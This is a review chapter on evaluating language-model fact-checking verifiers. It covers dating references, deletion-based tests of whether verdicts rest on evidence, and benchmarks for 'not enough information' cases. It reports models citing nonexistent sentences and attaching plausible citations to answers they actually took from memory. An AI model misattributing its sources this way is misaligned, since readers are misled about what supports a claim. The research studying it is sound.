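According to the appendix to *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo and colleagues took all 2,344 events on their list from the four Wikipedia timelines, and both filters only removed events. No one added an invented event or changed a year. The question doesn't include a year, so a model is never given a false one to accept. The surprise measure does include a year, but it is always the one from Wikipedia.

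HISTORY-EVENT therefore can't show whether a model would accept an invented event or date, although Luo and colleagues don't discuss this. A model that answers "yes" to every question and makes up the details scores the same as one that answers "no" when it lacks the information. Both score zero on events before the cutoff and count as free of leakage on events after it. For example, a model asked about the act that ended segregation could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1866, and the judge would score this the same as an honest "no".

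*Chronologic* rewards a model for declining to answer 62 of its 866 questions, for which the correct answer is "insufficient information". One asks for the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna, from the perspective of a 1924 radio textbook. These antennas didn't exist until the 1940s, so nobody could have answered in 1924. Talkie-1930 scored 22.6% on the group that includes these 62 questions, while GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1%. The group also covers knowledge and inference, so the scores don't show how often either model declined when it should have.

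Even these questions differ from a test with invented facts. The antenna is real, so a modern model can get the answer right by using the date it learned in training. It can't do this for an invented lecture by a real person, because the lecture has no true date.

### Which sentences a date covers

Every event in HISTORY-EVENT comes with its year. Most references are ordinary prose, in which one date may cover several sentences and then stop applying without any signal. The Harvard catalogue had a similar problem on a larger scale, with a date that was right for only the first volume of a series.

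A reference might read, "In 1911 Curie received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. She had married Pierre sixteen years earlier." The only year given is 1911, but the marriage took place in 1895. A verifier that applies 1911 to both sentences would refute the true claim that they married in 1895 and support the false claim that they married in 1911.

In *AI Historian*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system for this problem and tested it on the *Shiji*, a Chinese history completed around the start of the first century BCE. The *Shiji* spreads the story of a single war over separate biographies of the people who fought it. One chapter may give the month of an event, while another describes it without a date. The biography of the administrator Xiao He, for instance, mentions that he often assisted the future emperor Liu Bang after Liu Bang's uprising. To work out when this was, a reader has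 to find the uprising in Liu Bang's own chapter.

The system, AI Historian, divides the work into steps:

1. It identifies the people and the expressions of time in each sentence, and marks passages that look back to an earlier period.
2. It groups neighbouring sentences that share a date or a setting in time into a "TimeBlock". If a block has only a month, the system looks for the year in earlier blocks.
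3. It puts the blocks in the order in which the events happened, which may differ from the order of the text.
4. It looks for passages in other chapters about the same event or phase. It uses their dates only after checking that the passages really match.
5. It gives each block a range of months and keeps a link to the original sentences.

The system also records how precise each date is. Level 0 means the text gives no definite date, level 1 a year or season, level 2 a month and level 3 a day. At level 0, the system works out a range from the dated blocks on either side.

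Lu and colleagues scored the results by overlap. For each sentence, they compared the predicted months P with the months G chosen by experts, then calculated

overlap = total months in both P and G ÷ total months in either P or G

where both totals run over all the sentences in a case. If the experts chose January to March and the system chose February to May, the two ranges share two months out of five, so the overlap is 40%.

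Across 244 sentences, AI Historian scored 86.2% and people working without AI scored 81.3%. Direct prompting, in which a language model dates the sentences in a single step, scored 17.1%. Lu and colleagues report that it often placed sentences in the wrong historical period.

The comparison with people is weak, because the sentences came from only six cases and one person worked on each. The gap between AI Historian and direct prompting is more convincing, because Lu and colleagues repeated the test with five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and AI Historian did far better with every one. But the measure penalizes small errors heavily when the correct range is short. If the correct range is two months long and a model places it one year off, the overlap is zero, the same as if it were a century off. The 17.1% therefore shows that the dates were often wrong, but not by how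 much.

The models could do many of the individual steps. When Lu and colleagues asked 48 separate questions, such as whether a passage looks back in time or whether two passages describe the same event, directly prompted models answered 69% correctly and people answered 65% correctly. The models seem to have trouble when they do all the steps at once, since one early mistake about which date applies can shift the dates of all the sentences after it. A verifier that uses a long biography as its reference may be safer working out the dates first and then comparing them with the claim.

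### How precise a date has to be

People can agree on the date in the reference and still disagree about the claim. In *MERMAID*, Cao, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed 166 cases in which their fact-checking system disagreed with a dataset's labels. One was the claim that Justice William O. Douglas of the US Supreme Court was still alive in 1980, which was labelled false. Douglas died on 19 January 1980, so he was alive for part of that year. Cao and colleagues concluded that the label was wrong "under a year-level interpretation".

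*Factcheck-Bench* (2023) takes the claim from a chatbot's answer about the oldest Supreme Court justice in 1980, and uses that answer as an example of splitting text into atomic claims. The chatbot gave Douglas as the answer and argued that he "was still alive and would have been the oldest serving justice". That sentence splits into two claims, that he was alive and that he was the oldest serving justice. The second is false because he had retired in 1975. An annotator who read the answer only as a whole might have marked both claims false because the overall argument was wrong.

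For an event that happens at a single moment, such as a death, a rule can handle dates given with different precision. Let R be the period in which the reference places the event, and C the period in the claim. If R lies entirely within C, the reference supports the claim. If R and C don't overlap, the reference refutes it. If they overlap in any other way, there isn't enough information.

| Reference | Claim | Verdict |
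|---|---|---|
| Douglas died on 19 January 1980. | Douglas died in 1980. | Supported |
| Douglas died in 1980. | Douglas died on 19 January 1980. | Not enough information |
| Douglas died in January 1980. | Douglas died in 1979. | Refuted |

The rule doesn't settle the claim about Douglas, because being alive lasts for years. "Alive in 1980" can mean alive at some point during the year, which is true of him, or alive throughout it, which is false. The difference matters only in the year when something begins or ends, so it doesn't affect the claim that Curie lectured in Prague in 1936, two years after her death. When it does matter, a verifier needs an instruction about which meaning to use, or two careful checkers with the same reference can return opposite verdicts.

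Some claims have no date, such as Cao and colleagues' example that Canadians work an average of 1,702 hours a year. The average changes from year to year and depends on who measures it, so the claim could be right for one year and wrong for the next. A verifier that only compares it with the latest figure is checking a claim about the present, which may not be what the writer meant.

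## Verifiers that keep their verdict when the evidence is removed

Working out the dates in a reference helps only if the verifier then uses the reference. Deng and colleagues tested whether verifiers do by deleting the sentences a verifier cited and asking for its verdict again. A verifier that depends on its evidence should switch to "not enough information". The models they tested often kept their verdict, and ordinary training on fact-checking examples made this much more common.

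### Deleting the cited sentences

Their method is called Fact-Ablated Evaluation, where "ablation" means removing a part of something to see what changes. It works as follows:

1. The verifier reads a claim and a numbered list of sentences. It returns a verdict and the numbers of the sentences that justify it.
2. A program deletes those sentences.
3. The verifier judges the same claim against the remaining text and again cites sentences.
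4. The program deletes those too, and the cycle continues until the verifier has given a new verdict after each of four deletions.

Given the claim that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911 and the three-sentence reference about her birth, prizes and death, a verifier should return "supported" and cite the sentence about the prizes. If that sentence is removed, the correct verdict is "not enough information", because the reference then covers only her birth and death. A verifier that still returns "supported" must be relying on something other than the removed sentence.

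In an example from Deng and colleagues, a small Llama model checked the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After the program deleted the sentence that established this, the model still returned "supported" and cited an unrelated sentence. In other cases, models kept a verdict without citing anything, or cited sentence numbers that didn't exist. Deng and colleagues stopped after four deletions because accuracy had levelled off and further rounds mostly produced more citations to nonexistent sentences.

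### Three scores

Let a₀ be the share of claims that the verifier judges correctly with the full text, and aᵣ the share for which it gives that same correct verdict after r deletions. A good verifier has a high a₀, but its a₁ should be close to zero, because the remaining text no longer justifies the original verdict. The three scores, usually written as percentages, are:

- **Immediate Sensitivity** = 1 − a₁/a₀. This is the share of the original accuracy that disappears after the first deletion.
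- **End-State Retention** = 1 − a_R/a₀, where R is the number of deletions, here four. Despite its name, this score measures what the verifier has lost by the end, so higher is better.
- **Ideal Offset** = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_R)/R. This averages over all the deletions, and higher is again better.

The table gives the results on FEVER. The last two rows are for versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, that Deng and colleagues trained further.

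| Verifier | Accuracy with full text | Immediate Sensitivity | End-State Retention | Ideal Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.08% | 43.79 | 67.85 | 62.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.24% | 54.91 | 78.21 | 71.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.19% | 66.95 | 95.45 | 84.98 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.78% | 75.15 | 98.33 | 90.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.18% | 10.75 | 11.02 | 14.36 |
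| Llama-3.1-8B, REAL | 95.66% | 99.06 | 99.99 | 99.69 |

Llama's sensitivity of 43.79 means that it kept about 56% of its original accuracy after the first deletion. With the full text, it judged about 831 of 1,000 claims correctly. It still gave the original correct verdict on about 467 after the sentences it had cited were deleted, and on about 267 after four deletions.

GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate of the four untrained models, but Gemini, the least accurate, responded most to the deletions. Gemini's correct verdicts fell from about 808 per 1,000 claims to 201 after one deletion and 13 after four. Someone choosing a verifier by accuracy alone would have picked one that depended less on its evidence.

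A verifier can also be highly sensitive because it is generally reluctant to decide. On Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about the climate, Gemini judged only 48.62% correctly even with the full text. The correct verdict was always "supported" or "refuted", and models rarely switched directly between the two, so Gemini was probably abstaining on many claims it should have decided. Ideal Offset hides this problem because it uses raw accuracy, which gives a verifier credit for verdicts it never got right. Gemini's Ideal Offset on Climate-FEVER was 94.12, although the model kept about a quarter of its original accuracy after the first deletion.

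### Why ordinary fine-tuning made the problem worse

Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama by training it further on FEVER claims, each paired with text that contained the evidence. Its accuracy rose from 83.08% to 96.18%, but its sensitivity fell from 43.79 to 10.75. Out of 1,000 claims, the fine-tuned model judged about 962 correctly with the full text and kept the same verdict on about 858 of those after the first deletion.

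The training objective allows this because it only measures how the model does when the evidence is present. For each example, training tries to reduce this loss:

loss = −log P(correct verdict and evidence | claim, full text)

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the correct verdict and the right sentence numbers. A model can achieve this by basing its verdict on the evidence, or by finding the right sentences to cite but taking its verdict from memory. Training doesn't penalise a model that does the second for keeping its verdict when the evidence is removed, because every training example includes the evidence.

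The choice of training examples probably added to the effect. Deng and colleagues left out the FEVER claims labelled "not enough information", because these have no evidence documents and finding some would have introduced other sources of error. The fine-tuned model therefore never saw an example in which abstaining was correct, and it may have learned to stop abstaining. Its accuracy hardly changed between the first deletion and the fourth, which fits this explanation.

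That makes the figure of 10.75 less informative about memory than it looks. Fine-tuning probably taught Llama few new facts about the test claims, so greater knowledge is unlikely to explain the rise in surviving correct verdicts from 467 to 858. The model may have become more willing to answer from what it already knew. It may also have used clues in the remaining sentences or in the claim itself. FEVER's annotators made many false claims by negating or altering true ones, and a model can learn which kinds of wording tend to appear in false claims.

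### Training with and without the evidence

Deng and colleagues' remedy is REAL (Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning), which turns each training example into a pair. The first half is the ordinary example, with the full text and the correct verdict. The second half has the same claim and the same text without the evidence sentences, and the correct answer is "not enough information" with no citations. The loss adds the two together:

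loss = −log P(correct verdict and evidence | claim, full text) − log P(not enough information, no citations | claim, text without evidence)

Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 when the evidence is present, but gives "not enough information" a probability of only 0.01 when the evidence is deleted. The ordinary loss, using natural logarithms, is 0.11, which leaves little for training to reduce. REAL adds a loss of 4.61 for the case without evidence, and training can reduce it only by raising the probability of "not enough information" in that case.

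Both halves use the same document, which is sensible. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* that when the examples to answer and those to decline come from different sources, a model can learn to tell the sources apart instead of checking whether the text is sufficient.

With REAL, Llama reached 95.66% accuracy on FEVER and a sensitivity of 99.06. The method worked about as well on another model, Qwen-2.5-7B, whose sensitivity rose from 59.95 to 99.04. It also worked on three datasets that neither model had trained on, where Llama's sensitivity with REAL was 92.19 on scientific claims, 95.58 on climate claims and 92.64 on claims about COVID-19.

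These scores come from tests that make the same kind of change as the training, deleting evidence from a text that originally had it. The three sentences about Curie, by contrast, never mentioned a lecture in Prague in 1908, and they contain other dates and places that could mislead a verifier. Deng and colleagues excluded claims that were unresolved without any deletion from both the training and the tests, so the results don't show how often REAL would abstain on them.

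REAL was also less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on the climate claims, scoring 74.86% compared with 84.45%. On the other three datasets, the two methods were within about a point of each other. Deng and colleagues write that better use of evidence did not reduce accuracy, which is true when REAL is compared with untrained Llama. Too much abstention would explain the lower score on the climate claims. Zhang and colleagues found the same trade-off in question answering, where adding more examples of declining to the training data reduced unsupported answers but also made models decline questions that the text did answer.

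### When the text still contains the answer

A verifier that keeps its verdict after a deletion may be right to do so. Suppose the reference gives Curie's date of birth in one sentence and states in another that she was 66 when she died in July 1934. If the first sentence is deleted, the second still refutes the claim that she was born in 1865.

This causes trouble in training as well as in testing. FEVER's annotators marked enough evidence to justify each verdict, but not necessarily all the evidence in the text. If REAL deleted only the marked sentences, it could teach a model to abstain when the remaining text still justified a verdict. Deng and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and Qwen-2.5-32B each look for evidence, and added the sentences that at least two of them chose to the marked ones.

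The vote barely changed sensitivity on FEVER, which was 98.82 without it and 99.06 with it. It mainly helped models find evidence in unfamiliar material, such as the climate claims, where the share of annotated evidence that the model cited rose from 29% to 63%.

Repeated deletion gives some protection against duplicate evidence, because a verifier that finds a duplicate should cite it and then lose it in the next round. Gemini's results fit this pattern, since most of the verdicts that survived the first deletion were gone by the fourth. Llama's 267 surviving verdicts are harder to explain by duplicates. The protection fails when a verifier cites nothing or invents a sentence number, because the program then has nothing to delete and the next round uses the same text. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee that they removed all the evidence.

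Leftover evidence probably explains some of untrained Llama's low sensitivity. The model cited only 69% of the annotated sentences in its first answers, so about three in ten stayed in the text. Leftover evidence can't explain the gap between ordinary fine-tuning, with a sensitivity of 10.75, and REAL, with 99.06, because those two versions cited almost the same share of annotated sentences (85% and 86%).

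For the same reason, a sensitivity close to 100 isn't always a good sign. On the climate claims, REAL-trained Llama left 37% of the annotated sentences uncited. The first deletion therefore left those sentences in place, yet the model kept only about 4% of its accuracy. If some of them are enough to settle a claim on their own, the model was abstaining when it should have kept its verdict.

### How much comes from memory

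Deng and colleagues attribute the persistent verdicts to parametric knowledge. To look for signs of it in Llama, they recorded the model's internal state just before it answered, with the full text, after each deletion, and with no text. On FEVER, SciFact and Check-COVID, the deletions moved the internal state of Llama without REAL training towards its no-text state, while the REAL-trained version's state moved much less. This is consistent with a return to memory, but it's weak evidence, since deleting sentences also makes the input itself more like one with no text.

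Other experiments measure more directly how well models can judge claims from memory. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, had five open models label claims "supported" or "refuted" without any evidence. Llama-3.1-70B judged 83% of climate claims correctly without evidence and 84% with the annotated evidence. A high score on that dataset is therefore almost no evidence that a verifier uses its reference. On FEVEROUS, a harder dataset, the annotated evidence raised accuracy from 62% to 82%.

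Their results suggest another reason a verdict might stay the same after the evidence is deleted. Without evidence, Llama-3.1-70B correctly identified 91% of the false claims in FEVEROUS but only 34% of the true ones, so it heavily favoured "refuted". A verifier with this bias would keep many correct "refuted" verdicts after its evidence was removed, even if it remembered nothing about the subject. The cause would be treating a missing mention as a contradiction, a mistake that *LLMpedia*'s prompt warns against. Deng and colleagues' scores combine supported and refuted claims, so they can't be used to distinguish this bias from memory.

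Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, isolated the effect of memory by replacing the reference answer with a wrong one. Their thirteen judges each received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to say whether the candidate agreed with the reference. When the reference was wrong, a judge that followed its instructions would accept a candidate that matched it and reject the correct answer.

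GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacements were chosen at random. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement was an answer the judge already believed. This is strong evidence that the judges understood the task and that their own knowledge interfered. Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2.

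### Larger and newer models

Deng and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, all either small or cheaper versions of larger models. Stronger models may do better. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 never lost more than three points when the reference changed. But size alone didn't reliably help, since some larger Qwen models did worse than smaller ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested 39 open models, some of them from 2026, on a task closer to the deletion test. They gave each model the same question twice, once with a text that contained the answer and once with the key information altered so that the text no longer answered it. Gemma-4-31B answered 23% of the questions it should have declined. Qwen3.6-27B answered 28%, and 57% when it reasoned at length before replying. Some of these answers were correct even though the text no longer supported them, which suggests that the models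 recalled them from memory.

The problem therefore persists in newer open models, at least in question answering. GPT-5's result is encouraging, but its task was easier because the reference always contained an answer to follow. When the reference lacks the relevant evidence, a verifier has to recognize that the reference doesn't settle the claim.

### Answers from memory with a matching citation

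When a verifier keeps its verdict after the evidence is deleted, it is unclear whether the verdict came from memory or from the remaining text. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas and colleagues avoided most of that uncertainty by changing a fact in the passages, usually a date, instead of deleting it. A model that still reported the original version was probably using its memory. They discarded the 19% to 24% of cases in which a model reported neither the original nor the altered version.

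For example, when the passages about the Seljuk Empire were changed to give its founding date as 1866, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037, the date it had learned in training, and cited two of the passages. When the release of the first iPhone was changed to 1967, the same model answered 1967, which is false but faithful to the passages.

Among the Qwen models, the share of answers from memory rose with size, from 1.2% for the smallest (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion). Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, 15.7%, so model family also mattered. The share may rise with size because larger models remember more and can more often tell that an altered date is wrong. In about a quarter of all cases, the largest Qwen model reported the false date but added that it looked like an error. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as coming from the passages.

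The first version of this test changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a model could read 2016 in the title "2016 Summer Olympics" above a passage that now said 2029. The test then counted 2016 as an answer from memory. Abbas and colleagues found the mistake when people checked the labels. After they corrected it, Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

The citations would not warn a reader that an answer came from memory. Qwen2.5-7B attached a citation to all 35 of its answers from memory and to 96% of its answers from the passages. Abbas and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well entailment classifiers could expose the answers from memory, which they failed to do. AUROC here is the probability that a classifier gives a random answer from memory a lower support score than a random answer from the passages. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

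Four classifiers, each tested on answers from six models, averaged 0.53. Checking only the passage the model had cited gave 0.532 for Qwen2.5-7B. The classifier even gave that model's 35 answers from memory a higher average support score (0.329) than its answers from the passages (0.214).

The best detector Abbas and colleagues found compares how confidently the model predicts the date with and without the passages. Its AUROC averaged 0.79, but it wasn't accurate enough to be useful because most of the answers it flagged had come from the passages. It mainly detects whether the model already knew the date. In 191 of the 220 cases where Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original date without any passages, it still followed the altered passages.

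Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for *post-rationalization*, Wallat and colleagues' term for when a model attaches a citation that seems to fit an answer it didn't take from that source. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then copied "Heath Ledger plays the" from that answer to the end of an unrelated passage about a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon passage. This happened for 9% to 15% of cited sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model that other researchers had trained by rewarding correct answers did no better.

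Khan and Bhuyan point out that the model may only have been following its instruction to answer from the passages, since the cartoon passage now contained the words. Either way, the citation depended more on matching words than on which passage supported the answer. Fact-Ablated Evaluation deletes whatever the verifier cites, so if the verifier used one sentence and cited another, the program deletes the wrong one. A verdict that seems to come from memory may then still rest on evidence in the text.

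## Verifiers tested on references that do not settle the claim

In Deng and colleagues' deletion test, the reference settled the claim until a program removed the answer. Most references that leave a claim open never contained the answer. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had three annotators compare 1,913 claims from language models' answers with Japanese web pages. The final label was "not enough information" for 559 of the claims (29.2%). Only two claims in the whole set had no page to check, and the average claim had more than nine, so for nearly all of the 559, a search had found pages but they did not settle the claim.

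A verifier therefore has to recognise when a passage covers the right subject but lacks the one fact needed to check the claim. Many benchmarks train and test verifiers on an easier task.

### How benchmarks build silent references

FEVER has no evidence text for claims labelled "not enough information", so Thorne and colleagues had to supply some to train a verifier on all three verdicts. They tried using either a sentence from the Wikipedia page closest to the claim or a random sentence from anywhere in Wikipedia.

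References that don't settle the claim arise more naturally in SciFact, a set of 1,409 claims about biomedical research. For *Fact or Fiction* (2020), Wadden, Lin and colleagues collected sentences in which one paper cites another. Annotators turned these into claims without seeing the cited paper's abstract, and other annotators then compared each claim with that abstract. They found evidence in 63% of the abstracts. The rest were usually on the right subject but didn't settle the claim.

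Qiu and colleagues argue that this choice of substitute determines what a verifier learns. Their testing protocol, NEI-CAP (NEI means "not enough information"), records how each silent reference was made. The table shows the five constructions in their main experiment, with made-up examples for the claim that Curie lectured in Prague in 1908.

| Construction | What the verifier receives | Example |
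|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | A fixed or empty marker | "No evidence" |
| Unrelated passage | Text that belongs to another claim | A paragraph about glaciers |
| Fixed position | Non-evidential sentences from a predictable place in a document | The first sentence of an article |
| Near miss | A passage that a search ranks highly because it shares words with the claim | "Curie lectured in Paris in 1908." |
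| Cited document | Non-evidential sentences from a document cited for the claim | A paragraph about her childhood from a cited biography |

"Not enough information" is the correct verdict for all five references. But a verifier can reach that verdict on the placeholder without reading the claim, and on the glacier passage by noticing that the topic is different. Only the near miss and the cited document require the verifier to work out whether the passage says enough to settle the claim.

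### Training on one construction and testing on another

Qiu and colleagues made five versions of SciFact that differ only in the references that do not settle the claim. Each version has the same 177 test examples, of which 76 are supported, 40 are refuted and 61 lack enough information to settle the claim. All versions of a claim go either into training or into testing, so a verifier is never tested on a claim it was trained on.

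They trained DeBERTa, a small text classifier, on one version at a time and tested it on all five. The table gives its F1 score for the verdict "not enough information". F1 combines the share of the 61 examples the classifier found with the share of its "not enough information" verdicts that were correct. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means it found none of the examples.

| Trained on | Placeholder | Unrelated passage | Near miss | Cited document |
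|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unrelated passage | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 |
| Near miss | 0.725 | 0.676 | 0.675 | 0.561 |
| Cited document | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.508 | 0.578 |
| All five constructions | 0.903 | 0.901 | 0.802 | 0.803 |

Qiu and colleagues trained three classifiers, DeBERTa, RoBERTa and SciBERT, on placeholders, five times each from different random starting points. All fifteen runs scored exactly 1 on placeholders and 0 on near misses, never returning "not enough information" for a near miss. A benchmark that used placeholders for both training and testing would have given all three classifiers a perfect score.

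The placeholder-trained DeBERTa seems to have learned that a short reference doesn't settle a claim. A placeholder is two tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), while the published averages imply about 265 tokens for a reference that settles its claim. The fixed-position references come out at about 22 tokens, and DeBERTa scored 0.947 on those without having seen any in training. It also recognised 90% of a separate set of 114 human-checked references, which averaged 24 tokens and came from the same documents as the real evidence. SciBERT recognised none of those 114 after the same training, so it may have learned the placeholder text itself.

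Training on a mix of all five versions helped a lot, although part of the improvement may come from the larger training set. The resulting verifier still did better on the easy references than on the hard ones.

### The 54 hard cases

A passage that a program picks as a near miss may actually settle the claim, so two annotators read 250 of the near misses and cited passages without seeing how they had been made. They judged that 223 were insufficient, 14 supported the claim and 13 refuted it. They classed 195 of the 223 as hard, and most of the other 28 were on a different topic. Only 54 of the hard passages belonged to the claims set aside for testing.

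The correct verdict for all 54 is "not enough information", so the table shows how often DeBERTa gave that verdict and which wrong verdict it gave otherwise.

| Trained on | Not enough information (correct) | Supported | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 69.1% | 14.2% | 16.7% |
| Cited document | 67.9% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Unrelated passage | 21.6% | 57.4% | 21.0% |
| Placeholder | 0.0% | 87.0% | 13.0% |
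| Fixed position | 0.0% | 90.7% | 9.3% |

The sample is small but large enough to detect differences of this size. The verifier with placeholder training got none of 54 right, so its true rate is unlikely to be above 6.6%, while the 95% interval for near-miss training is 59% to 79%. The sample can't distinguish near-miss training from cited-document training. Qiu and colleagues chose the cases for being hard, so the sample also can't show how common such cases are in practice.

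### How shared words lead to a false "supported"

In placeholder training, every passage of real text was paired with a claim that it supported or refuted. The classifier is therefore effectively limited to those two verdicts when it is given a near miss, a related passage that doesn't settle the claim.

When a reference doesn't settle a claim, the words they share bias a verifier towards "supported". A passage that establishes a claim usually repeats much of its wording, so a classifier can do well in training by treating a close match as support. The passage "Curie lectured in Paris in 1908" shares five of its six words with the claim "Curie lectured in Prague in 1908", but it names a different city. A verifier has to detect that the passage doesn't mention Prague, and also that a lecture in Paris doesn't rule out another in Prague the same year.

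Training on unrelated passages leaves the same weakness. In the audit by Qiu and colleagues, unrelated passages covered about 9% of the claim's wording, while the human-checked hard passages covered 48%. A classifier can tell unrelated passages from real evidence because they share few words with the claim, but that test would also accept a closely related passage that doesn't settle the claim.

This explanation fits the results, but Qiu and colleagues didn't test it directly, for example by rewording the near misses so that they shared fewer words with the claim. They describe the errors as high-confidence misclassification, but the placeholder-trained DeBERTa had high confidence only that the passage settled the claim, and little confidence about whether it supported or refuted it. On the 54 cases, it gave "not enough information" an average probability of 1%, "supported" 54% and "refuted"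 45%. Of SciBERT's errors, 57% were "supported" and 43% were "refuted".

### A language model that lost the ability in training

Classifiers like DeBERTa learn the three verdicts entirely from their training examples. A general language model has already learned something about what "not enough information" means, so bad examples might affect it less. Qiu and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024.

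With only a prompt, Qwen gave the correct verdict on 96.3% of the 54 hard cases. Some of this accuracy came from general caution. Across the five versions of the test set, Qwen answered "not enough information" for 45.3% of examples, though that verdict was correct for 34.5%. It answered "refuted" for only 9.3%, though that was correct for 22.6%.

They then fine-tuned it in three ways on 831 examples. The supported and refuted examples stayed the same, and only the references for the 294 insufficient ones changed.

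| Qwen2.5-7B | F1 on placeholders | F1 on near misses and cited documents | Correct on the 54 hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.847 | 0.793 | 96.3% |
| Fine-tuned on placeholders | 1.000 | 0.054 | 1.1% |
| Fine-tuned on near misses and cited documents | 0.920 | 0.834 | 90.0% |
| Fine-tuned on all five constructions | 0.955 | 0.817 | 85.6% |

Fine-tuning on placeholders almost erased an ability the model already had, though someone who looked only at the placeholder column would have concluded that the fine-tuning worked. The result resembles what happened when Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama without any insufficient examples, and placeholders seem little better than leaving the verdict out.

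The other two versions scored slightly below the untrained model on the hard cases but were better verifiers overall, because they stopped overusing "not enough information" and recognised more of the refuted claims. Qwen is the only language model in this comparison. Qiu and colleagues had planned to include Llama-3.1-8B but dropped it because its verdicts depended too much on the order of the three options.

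### Weaker evidence from Wikipedia claims

Qiu and colleagues repeated a small part of the experiment on two sets of claims about Wikipedia. On FEVER, a model trained on placeholders again scored 1 on placeholders and 0 on near misses. However, the FEVER models were simple and worked from weighted word counts, so their failure is only weak evidence about modern verifiers.

The other set, HoVer, contains claims that need facts from several articles. One is that Brett Herron's team competes in the Pro14 and the European Rugby Champions Cup. To check it, a verifier has to know which team Herron plays for and which competitions that team enters. Qiu and colleagues removed one necessary fact from each reference, and a placeholder-trained model still gave "supported" a probability of 98% for the Herron claim. It never returned "not enough information" for the cases with a missing fact. Nobody checked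 by hand that these references were insufficient. About one in nine SciFact candidates turned out to have a sufficient reference, so HoVer probably has some too, though not enough to explain a score of zero.

Systems that search for their own evidence also have trouble with the same verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (2026) reports that no system in the second AVeriTeC shared task, a competition in checking real-world claims, scored above 0.1 on claims whose evidence was insufficient or conflicting. Some of these errors may have come from the search rather than the verdict step.

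### When silence does refute a claim

On all of these tests, a verifier could answer correctly by always returning "not enough information" when the reference doesn't mention what the claim describes. *LLMpedia*'s prompt makes that a fixed rule. The rule fails when the reference is complete, because the omission is then evidence that the claim is false.

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, tested whether models can tell complete references from incomplete ones. Their models had to choose between two labels for a fact that the reference doesn't mention. "Certified negative" means that the omission justifies the answer "no", and "unknown" means that it doesn't. Let S(q) be everything the question asks about and S(E) everything the reference covers. The label is "certified negative" only if

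the reference is complete for S(E), and S(q) lies entirely within S(E).

The reference must therefore be complete for the right entity, period and attribute. Charles Darwin, for example, was a fellow of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, but never its president.

| Reference | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Complete list of the Royal Society's presidents | Darwin was president of the Royal Society. | Refuted |
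| Short biography of Darwin that doesn't mention the presidency | Darwin was president of the Royal Society. | Not enough information |
| Complete list of the Linnean Society's presidents | Darwin was president of the Royal Society. | Not enough information (wrong entity) |
| Complete list of the Royal Society's presidents up to 1850 | Darwin was president of the Royal Society in the 1870s. | Not enough information (wrong period) |
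| Complete list of the Royal Society's presidents | Darwin was a fellow of the Royal Society. | Not enough information (wrong attribute) |

If the biography ran to 600 pages and covered all of Darwin's minor honours, its omission of the presidency would be good evidence against the claim, but the rule has no label for "probably not". The rule also relies on the list being accurate.

### The same facts with different coverage

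The main part of the benchmark, CROWN-QA, consists of 2,500 pairs of invented examples about student records, grant eligibility, medical contraindications, legal rules and conference proceedings. The two examples in each pair have the same question and listed facts, and differ only in how they describe the reference's coverage.

In one pair, the question is whether a fictional conference, MLConf 2025, published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. Both references list the same three titles, none of which contains the phrase. In one, the titles come from the "master index" of the proceedings, so the correct label is "certified negative". In the other, they come from the "highlights digest", so it is "unknown".

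In half of the pairs, the second reference is partial, like the digest. In the other half, it is complete but has the wrong scope, such as an index of one track when the question covers all tracks. A model gets credit for a pair only if both answers are right, so always answering "no" or always answering "unknown" scores zero.

Min, Edemacu and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Claude Haiku 4.5, all small models by the standards of 2026. When the prompt didn't explain the rule, the models got 43%, 23% and 48% of the pairs right, respectively, compared with 25% for random guessing. All three answered "no" when it wasn't justified more often than they answered "unknown" when "no" was justified.

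Partial references caused more trouble than references with the wrong scope. With the bare prompt, Claude Haiku got 69% of the wrong-scope pairs right and 26% of the partial ones. How the reference conveyed its coverage mattered even more. When the models had the rule and reasoned step by step, they got 95% to 100% of the partial pairs right if the text stated whether the list was complete. They got only 6% to 15% right if the source's name was the only clue, as with "master index" and "highlights digest". They usually accepted both the index and the digest as complete, when only the index was.

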